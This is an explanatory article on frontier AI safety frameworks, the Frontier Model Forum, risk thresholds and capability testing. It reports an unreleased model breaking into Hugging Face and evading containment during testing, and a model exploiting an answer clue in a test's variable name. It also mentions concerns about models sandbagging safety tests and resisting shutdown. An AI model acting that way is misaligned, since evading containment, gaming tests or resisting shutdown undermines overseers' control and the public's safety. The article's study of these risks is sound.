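# AI safety risk assessment frameworks and best practices in industry coalitions

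## What industry coalitions and AI risk frameworks are

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from them, such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. In an industry coalition, competing developers share safety information and try to agree on how to manage these risks. The main coalition, the Frontier Model Forum, dates from July 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework two months later. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published one. These practices were voluntary at first, but lawmakers in the European Union and California have since made parts of them compulsory.

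### Frontier models and the documents about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes whenever better models come out. The Frontier Model Forum needed a more precise definition to decide who could join. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A model can therefore qualify even if it trails the current leader. The Forum deliberately chose this loose definition to let more companies take part.

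Lawmakers have mostly used thresholds based on computing power instead. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the EU's threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the single arithmetic steps a computer performs to train the model) and California's and New York's at 10²⁶, ten times higher. A regulator can apply such a threshold without testing the model, and a company knows before training starts whether its model will exceed it. But the threshold stays fixed while developers learn to get more ability out of each operation, so a model under it today may be more capable than one that was over it a few years ago.

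Anthropic calls its safety framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Under most such frameworks, if tests show that a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company must have specified protections in place before it goes further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes a typical example from OpenAI. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI then may not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Frontier Model Forum finds that frameworks typically also explain how the company chooses which risks to address and who inside the company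 is responsible for the process.

A company writes its own framework and can change it. Unless a law requires compliance, the framework binds only that company, and only as a public promise does. California's Senate Bill 53 is one such law, requiring large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

In a best-practice document, a group of organisations describes how a safety task is done or how it should be done. Some of the Frontier Model Forum's papers mainly record what its members currently do. For example, the Forum describes its March 2025 brief on how much of a biological safety test to make public as preliminary thinking across member firms. Companies do not have to follow such documents, even if their staff helped write them.

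Standards go through a more formal procedure, in which a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, drafts a text, invites comments and holds a vote. Ideally, the text is precise enough for an auditor to certify a company against it. A standard has force only when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it. Frontier AI has no settled standard of this kind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company frameworks with existing standards to recommend what a future one should contain.

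A code of practice is usually closer to a law. The most relevant example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in a process run by the European Commission. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its wording is tighter than that of most company frameworks. According to the passages that METR reproduces, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

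### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the membership has stayed at six since then. xAI and Nvidia, which have both published frameworks, are not members, and neither is any Chinese developer.

The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The founders' original list, reported in Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), also included support for models that would help with problems in health and the environment. The Forum now focuses on large-scale threats to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear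 weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, very little compared with what its members spend on AI. Members' representatives also make up the board that oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The report lists six board members, one from each company, and four of them hold posts in policy or global affairs. Its papers can still be right, but because the companies that the Forum advises also fund and supervise it, the papers probably won't go much further than six competitors can jointly accept.

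To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and promise at least three years of financial support. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires members to disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, and to have review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release. The conditions do not set a level of risk at which a member must delay a release.

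The Frontier Model Forum mostly publishes short issue briefs and longer technical reports. Its *Publications* page listed eighteen briefs and five reports by the end of July 2026, starting with an October 2023 brief on what "red teaming" (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) means. Each technical report covers roughly one part of a safety framework: testing capabilities, classifying risks and setting thresholds, building safeguards, using outside assessors, or managing cyber risk.

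It also funds research. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, awarded $4 million to twelve recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to eleven in its second. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, for which the biosecurity group SecureBio compiled 322 questions, many with laboratory photographs, to test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments. Developers can use such a test directly to check a model against a biological threshold, and it may stay useful longer than many of the briefs.

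Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share some information privately. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities in their models, people trying to steal or manipulate the models, and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and that the Forum planned to try the same with frontier developers outside its membership. The update gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much information members share.

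The Forum has a policy of not lobbying. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, repeated this to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives and said he would not argue for specific measures. In the same testimony, however, he advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets companies share.

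### Other coalitions

Several other bodies have overlapping members but different purposes. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, includes civil-society groups, academics and media organisations and writes guidance on AI's effects on society. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, builds shared benchmarks, at first for the speed of AI hardware and later also for the safety of chatbots' answers. The Coalition for Secure AI, launched in 2024, develops open guidance and tools for protecting AI systems against attack. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026 with partners including Cisco, IBM and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, wants defenders to have strong AI security tools that they can inspect and control themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that Hugging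 Face had just suffered a break-in and found that the safeguards on closed commercial models blocked it from analysing the attack.

Of all these, the Frontier Model Forum is the one that works on safety frameworks as such.

### From the White House to Seoul and after

Voluntary commitments began in July 2023, when seven companies met President Biden at the White House and agreed to test models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. The companies went on to keep these commitments to very different degrees. Four of the seven founded the Frontier Model Forum the week after the meeting. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, building on an idea that METR had introduced that year, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December.

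The Frontier AI Safety Commitments turned these individual experiments into a general expectation. The UK and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organizations initially signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

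AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has eight numbered promises. The signers undertake to:

1. assess the risks of their models throughout development and use, including before deployment;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them;
3. explain how their safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds;
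4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if they judge that the remaining risk is below it;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
6. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work;
7. be open about how they are carrying it out;
8. explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the framework.

The fourth promise, the strongest, commits signers "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Much of the rest leaves companies discretion, and the phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. A company can keep the eighth promise by explaining that no outsider is involved. The seventh allows signers to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, and it names no one but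 the company to weigh the two. The thresholds could be based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The closing definitions add that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

Ten of the sixteen companies that signed at the summit had published a framework by the end of 2025. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Four more companies signed after the summit, and two of them published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve.

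In autumn 2026 companies turned from separate frameworks to joint pledges, making several within about ten weeks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning an industry-run rule-maker, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Stan expected by early 2027 (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House at the end of September. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined the Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA criticised the call as toothless (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). In early December several of the same companies signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in Britain. Under one principle, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and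 transparent by design". LaCasse could not establish whether the principles bind anyone (*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### What makes a framework usable

It is hard to say what a company would have to do to break a promise like that. A usable framework avoids the problem in three ways: a reader can predict from it what the company will do, the company's staff can carry it out, and an outsider can check afterwards whether they did. Two versions of the same invented commitment show how much depends on the wording. The first is vague:

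> Before releasing a frontier model, we will rigorously evaluate it for biological risks and put appropriate safeguards in place where those risks are significant.

The second is checkable:

> Before any customer gets access to a new frontier model, our biosecurity team will run the virology test in Annex B on a version of the model without refusal training. If that version answers more than 40% of the questions correctly, we will not release the model until the outside evaluator named in Annex C has spent ten working days attacking its safeguards and confirmed in writing that they let through correct answers to no more than 2% of the questions. Within 14 days of release we will publish the score, the dates of both tests and the evaluator's conclusion. Only the chief executive may grant an exception, and we will publish any exception, with reasons, by the same deadline.

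Suppose a model scores 45%. Nobody can tell from the vague version whether the company will release it. Under the checkable version the release waits for the evaluator, or the chief executive makes an exception and has to own it in public. The difference for staff is at least as large. "Rigorously", "appropriate" and "significant" leave the decision to whoever is running the tests in the week before a launch, probably with a sales team waiting. The longer text gives that person a test, a version of the model to run it on, a number and an evaluator to call. Afterwards, a company that had spent a single afternoon on testing could claim in good faith to have kept the vague promise. A journalist could check the detailed one on day fifteen by looking for the results, and if they were missing, that would already be a breach. (The journalist would still be trusting the company about the first score,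 since only the second test involves anyone from outside.)

A commitment can pass one part of the test and fail another. A company might promise never to release a model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a thousand deaths, but staff could not carry this out because no team has an accepted way to measure such a probability. Staff can follow detailed internal procedures, but if the company doesn't publish them, outsiders will never know. xAI's framework, in an opening sentence that METR quotes, describes "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". The word "may" does not commit xAI to using the metrics, so a reader cannot predict much from them.

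Precision also has a drawback, because tests go out of date and a company that has publicly named one may be stuck with it. The Seoul signers dealt with this by allowing changes to their approaches if they publish the changes and the reasons. That seems about right, because outsiders can then check the changes too. A precise commitment can still be a bad one. The 40% line in the invented example could be far too high, or the virology test could miss the skills that matter most to an attacker. But critics could at least dispute the specific number and test.

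## Choosing the risks and setting the thresholds

By the time a company writes a threshold such as "40% on the virology test" into its framework, it has already chosen which harms the framework covers, worked out how a model could contribute to them, and decided how much risk it will accept. These decisions are harder than setting the threshold, and someone who objects to the 40% usually disagrees with one of them.

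### Which risks a framework covers

Companies handle most risks from AI through ordinary policies and keep their safety frameworks for a few extreme ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of its members' practice, gives four tests for including a risk. First, the model has to add to the danger, which it doesn't do if it merely replaces a search engine. Second, the harm has to be severe and large, meaning many people badly hurt or tens of billions of dollars lost. Third, the path from the model to the harm has to be credible, though the harm can be unlikely. Fourth, the harm has to come too fast for anyone to respond, or be impossible to undo. AI-written scam emails are a credible danger and may cost a great deal in total, but they would probably fail the last test because the damage builds up slowly enough for banks and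 police to react.

Companies set very different thresholds for "severe" harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would therefore meet only the second threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence.

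OpenAI also requires that the ability be measurable, since nobody can enforce a threshold on something they can't measure. Risks that fail any of the criteria go into "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. In April 2025 these included models that deliberately underperform in safety tests, models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and models that carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack with no human directing them. None of these had a threshold, though they are among the main concerns of people who fear losing control of AI.

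The Forum's members largely agree on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, which covers models that act against people's intentions and models that rapidly speed up AI research. Every member includes at least two. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind covered all three domains and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's current thresholds, in force since July 2026, cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but include no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

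Legal requirements can also lead a company to cover a risk it would not have chosen. Manipulation is missing from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but appears in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no levels for it, and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

### Threat modelling

"Cyberattacks" is too broad a heading to test a model against. Threat modelling, which AI developers borrowed from cybersecurity and national security, narrows it down to particular abilities. Take an invented case in which a criminal group wants to bring down several banks' payment systems at once. An analyst would:

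1. describe the outcome and the people who want it, including their skills, money and numbers;
2. break the plan into the stages they would have to complete;
3. ask what stops such a group at each stage today, whether lack of expertise, time, equipment or the fear of getting caught;
4. ask which of those obstacles a model could remove, and what other tools the group would need;
5. turn the answers into abilities that a team can test for.

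Most of the insight comes from the third step. If a group's main obstacle is something a model can't supply, help with everything else matters much less. OpenAI gives this as one reason for putting biological threats ahead of nuclear ones: a bomb-maker still needs fissile material and specialised equipment, however good the advice. (It adds that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons anyway, because so much of the information is classified.)

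Thresholds also depend on who the attacker is assumed to be. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic assumes people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, who lack knowledge. For novel weapons, it assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which still needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model could help the first group a lot and the second hardly at all, so Anthropic needs two thresholds and two sets of tests. In May 2026, it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons to match this description of the attacker more closely.

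Analysts can also work in the opposite direction, starting from what a model can do and asking what harm might follow. The Frontier Model Forum finds that good threat modelling usually combines both approaches. Its members draw on forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. Google DeepMind identifies the main paths to severe harm and defines its thresholds as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to follow them (quoted by METR).

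These steps cover only the risks that somebody has already thought of. A fixed list also affects what a company finds later, because teams build tests for the listed risks and find problems mainly where they have tests. Some developers therefore study how people use their released models, or consult experts in fields the list doesn't cover. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues, 2025) adds open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a particular harm in mind. Anything they find can go through the same threat modelling as the known risks.

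A list can also fail even when it contains the right risk. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, who is quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Yet OpenAI's April 2025 framework had described a very similar scenario, in which a model with strong hacking skills acts without direction and gets around the company's own containment. The framework included the ability to act for long periods without direction among its research categories, but gave it no threshold of its own. OpenAI had foreseen the danger but misjudged how soon it would arrive, and brainstorming about new risks would not have fixed that.

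### From a risk tolerance to paired indicators

A threat model describes how harm could happen, but a developer still has to decide how much risk is too much. Campos and colleagues adapt a method from established risk management. The developer first states a risk tolerance, the highest probability it will accept for harm of a given severity. No test measures that probability directly, so the developer chooses two measurable stand-ins. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, tracks how dangerous the model is. A key control indicator, such as the share of attackers the safeguards stop, tracks how well the safeguards work.

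The developer then sets a rule that if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching one. A single risk can have several such pairs of levels, with stricter controls as the model becomes more capable. Each pair should be strict enough to keep the risk within the tolerance.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model enables a cyberattack costing $10 billion or more. Its analysts estimate that 20 groups a year would seriously attempt one with the model's help. They then ask experts how much the model, without safeguards, would raise each group's chance of success, depending on the model's score on a hacking test. Multiplying the number of groups by the added chance per group approximates the total added risk when the probabilities are small.

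| Score on the hacking test | Added chance that one group succeeds | Added risk per year without safeguards | Share of groups that safeguards may let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 200,000 | 0.01% | No safeguards needed |
| 30% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.1% | No safeguards needed |
| 45% | 1 in 2,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 60% | 1 in 500 | 4% | 2.5% |

The capability threshold is a score of 30%, because any model above it would exceed the tolerance if the developer released it without safeguards. If a new model scores 60%, its risk without safeguards is 20 × 1/500, or 4% a year. That is forty times the tolerance, so the safeguards must stop all but one in forty determined groups. The developer can commit to releasing a model that scores 60% only once testing shows that no more than 2.5% of these groups get past its safeguards.

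The 2.5% refers to groups rather than individual requests, and the difference matters. If the safeguards blocked 97.5% of requests, and each outcome were independent, a group that made forty requests would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

Of the inputs, only the test score and the results of attacking the safeguards are measurements, and even these may not carry over to real attackers. The number of groups and their chances of success are guesses, with hardly any past cases to check them against. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can often use historical rates of component failure, whereas numbers for frontier AI tend to come from experts. No evidence could show the 0.1% tolerance to be correct, because it is a judgement about what danger other people should have to live with. The Forum accepts that developers shouldn't make that judgement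 on their own.

If the analysts were wrong and 200 groups would try, the capability threshold would fall from a score of 30% to 20%, and the safeguards on the new model could let through at most 0.25% of groups instead of 2.5%. If a developer publishes its calculation, critics can at least see which guess to challenge.

### How companies word their thresholds

No major company's framework contains a complete calculation like this one, but most keep the same two-part structure. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model could enable severe harm without safeguards. A residual-risk threshold is the test the model must then pass with its safeguards in place.

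The wording for known biological and chemical weapons shows the difference. Anthropic's and OpenAI's entries come from their 2026 documents, and Microsoft's comes from its 2025 framework, as METR and the Frontier Model Forum quote it.

| Company | Capability threshold | Test with safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | A "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
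| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", with safety margins |
| Microsoft | "High" level: gives a medium-skilled person meaningful help with a known weapon, or an expert with a novel one | Mitigations "effectively reduce potential harms" |

The middle column is fairly concrete. A biologist could design an experiment to test whether a model gives a novice meaningful help, even if people would argue about what counts as meaningful. The right-hand column is much vaguer. "Acceptable" has no number attached, and a safeguard could effectively reduce harm while leaving a great deal of it. A reader can roughly predict when these companies will start adding protections but has little idea how good the protections must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025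 version, similarly argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance.

Anthropic's test is part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for known weapons but doesn't guarantee that it will. An earlier version of the policy tied release to specified safeguards.

A threshold is also less useful if the company hasn't decided what to do when a model reaches it. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "Critical" level, which is above "High", needs safeguards during development as well as before release. But in the April 2025 version, OpenAI had not worked out what the Critical safeguards would be, and promised to halt further development until it had. In August 2026 it found early evidence that a model called Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work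 on Astra, required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which used roughly 20% more computing, and announced that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. The threshold did make OpenAI stop, but the company then had to set the standard for continuing while a finished model was waiting, which is when the pressure to choose an easy standard is greatest.

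### When nobody can estimate the probabilities

A developer that distrusts its own numbers can treat a model as dangerous until tests rule the danger out. OpenAI has done this with some models, applying a threshold without direct evidence that they had reached it. It also treats any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, because users may later find better ways to get results out of it. This approach will sometimes put expensive safeguards on a harmless model. That is usually better than risking irreversible harm, but a company that does it too often will be tempted to loosen the test.

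Another option is to replace the calculation with a structured argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the danger from misaligned models into eight claims with verbal likelihoods. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on past models, experiments, training methods and direct assessment. A critic can challenge each claim separately, which is an advantage over a bare assurance. But four moderately reassuring pieces of evidence are very reassuring together only if they are fairly independent, and verbal likelihoods are difficult to compare with a risk tolerance. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge.

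Precise definitions don't always help either. Part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is that AI must plausibly be a main reason why the company makes, or expects to make, as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. If normal progress would make models 9 times better on some measure in a year, the threshold would be 81 times (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical level for the same risk sets a much higher bar for speed, which is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A research agent that outperforms human scientists would also meet the Critical level.

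Both companies set numerical thresholds, but applying them requires measuring the speed of AI progress and working out how much of it is due to AI. Anthropic revised its definition in April and July 2026, and wrote in the second revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The result then came close to the threshold, as Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures, but nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to distinguish that from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

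On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time a benchmark shows that research has sped up, the research has already happened and the safeguards are late. But a forecast gives outsiders even less to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

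### Fixed baselines and marginal risk

The worked example measured how much the model added to the chance of success, but it didn't specify the baseline. Some developers use the world at a fixed date. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for biology and chemistry, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons. Others consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools and rival models. Meta counts only "net new" outcomes, and Microsoft considers models that anyone can already download.

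There are good arguments for using marginal risk. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects almost nobody and deprives legitimate users of it. A fixed baseline also becomes less realistic over time, because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Frontier Model Forum warns that one company may be unable to keep to a strict historical standard if its competitors don't.

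Marginal comparisons, however, allow what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each new release raises the risk of a major attack by 5% over the level just before it, and every company regards 5% as too small to worry about. After ten releases the risk is about 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and after fifteen it has more than doubled, even though every company has followed its own rule. If the companies had instead limited the total increase to 20% above a fixed baseline, the fourth release would have exceeded the limit (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22).

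The same reasoning can fail without any gradual build-up. If two companies have equally dangerous models on the market, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make little difference, even though withdrawing both might make a large one. A careless developer can also make matters worse by releasing a dangerous model first, because that model becomes part of the baseline for other developers.

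A developer can use both baselines, measuring and publishing the total risk against a fixed date and bringing in the marginal comparison only when it decides what to do. Anthropic now promises something close to this. It will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models. If industry-wide risk is high and the marginal argument helps justify going ahead, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Using both baselines seems better than using either alone, because readers can at least see the total growing.

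### When a rival does less

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor moves ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google's clause is looser. As quoted by the Frontier Model Forum in 2025, Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

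Anthropic once had a clause much like OpenAI's, with an added promise to argue for regulation. It would apply strict safeguards by default, with an exception if a rival's safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic reversed this approach. It now leaves itself more freedom by default and commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its automated-research threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic may still pause in other circumstances, but has not promised to. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. These commitments may rarely apply when several companies are within a few months of each other and reveal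 little about their safeguards.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the total danger depends on all developers. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence policy. Holden Karnofsky, defending the new policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise them. The argument has some force, because an unconditional promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives less assurance than it appears to, and admitting the conditions in advance is more honest.

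But Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Also, if every company may loosen its safeguards when another does, the least careful developer strongly influences everyone's standards, and each company can expect its own lapses to excuse the next. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this effect, but a company can meet it by being only slightly more protective than the least careful developer.

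Some of the conditions are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether OpenAI has publicly announced an adjustment, but OpenAI itself judges whether the adjustment "meaningfully" raises the overall risk, and it would do so just after losing ground to a competitor. A stronger clause would name the safeguard that the company may relax and the evidence it needs about the rival, and set an expiry date for the exception. Companies would also need to know more about one another's protections. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to being at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to know what that baseline is.

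## Testing a model and its safeguards against the thresholds

To judge a model against its thresholds, a company needs capability tests, which estimate how much harm the model could help cause without safeguards, and safeguard tests, which estimate how hard it is to get that help from the version people will use. A team can run every test its framework lists and still reach the wrong conclusion, usually because it didn't push the model hard enough or ran the tests too few times.

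### What each kind of capability test can show

Companies tend to start with quick comparisons, then run slower, more realistic tests if the comparisons leave doubt. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 survey of industry practice, covers the main methods.

The quickest test is to compare a new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. A team runs both through the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and has results within days. If the new model does worse on all of them, the company can usually stop testing. It can also stop if the two do about equally well and the new model will get the same safeguards. This is a sensible way to clear a small model, but it is much less useful for the models that frameworks are meant for, which outperform all their predecessors.

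Benchmarks also stop measuring improvement once a model completes every task. Meserole told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos had done so on CyBench, a widely used hacking benchmark. A high score may also reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But it may have seen some of the flaws in training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI built a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

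Tests can also contain clues to their answers. In a protein-binding test, some unfinished versions of the model inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that each question had exactly one right answer. OpenAI found this by reading transcripts and is retiring the test.

If a comparison can't rule out that a model crosses a threshold, testers go back to the threat model and pick an ability that attackers lack today. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles to making known biological weapons is practical laboratory skill, especially know-how that rarely appears in papers. It runs four tests of this skill on its models and compares their scores with experts' scores.

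| Test | Experts' score, used as a warning level | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, partly from images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Repairing published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Repairing unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the warning level on three of the four tests, and treats it as having reached the High threshold. One of those three results, on the know-how test, depends entirely on how OpenAI handles refusals. Astra fell well short of the experts until OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. Doing so probably overstates Astra's ability, since it would have got some of those questions wrong, but a team that ignored refusals could have mistaken the effect of safety training for a lack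 of knowledge.

Companies also hire specialists to red-team a model for dangerous abilities, following up on its answers and changing approach as an attacker would. These specialists can find problems that benchmark writers missed, but the results depend on who they are and how much time they have, which makes it hard to compare two models. Benchmarks and red-teaming can both mislead if the experts chose the wrong obstacle to test. Both can also miss what an attacker could do by combining two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.

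The most direct evidence comes from studies that measure how much a model helps people. Researchers give one group of novices the model and another only ordinary online resources, ask both to carry out a safe stand-in for part of an attack, and compare success rates. When the groups are small, the results are noisy. If three of fifteen people succeed with the model and one of fifteen without it, the difference could easily be luck. The researchers also supply a goal, a laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. Because these studies are expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests using them occasionally to check the general level of risk rather than repeating them for every model.

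### Making a result usable

A company should test for a harm before it becomes possible. Amateurs can't misuse a model until they have access to it, so tests for that can wait until shortly before release. But a model that might act on its own, deceive its testers or attract thieves can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. Tests of a model's hacking ability also need strong containment, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

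But training keeps changing the model, so an early result may not hold for the finished version, and the Forum does not yet consider the methods for checking this reliable. Late versions therefore need testing as well, often in a hurry. The Forum allows a few days to a couple of weeks for tests of specific dangerous abilities, and longer if they turn up something worrying. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, had three days with a near-final version of Astra.

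The result also depends on elicitation, meaning how hard testers work to draw out what a model can do. Good practice is to test a version with few or no refusals, give it suitable tools, and put in about as much effort as the attackers in the threat model could. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports how far models get through a simulated network as they use more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), up to 100 million per run. If a model is still making progress when it reaches the limit, it would probably have done better with more tokens.

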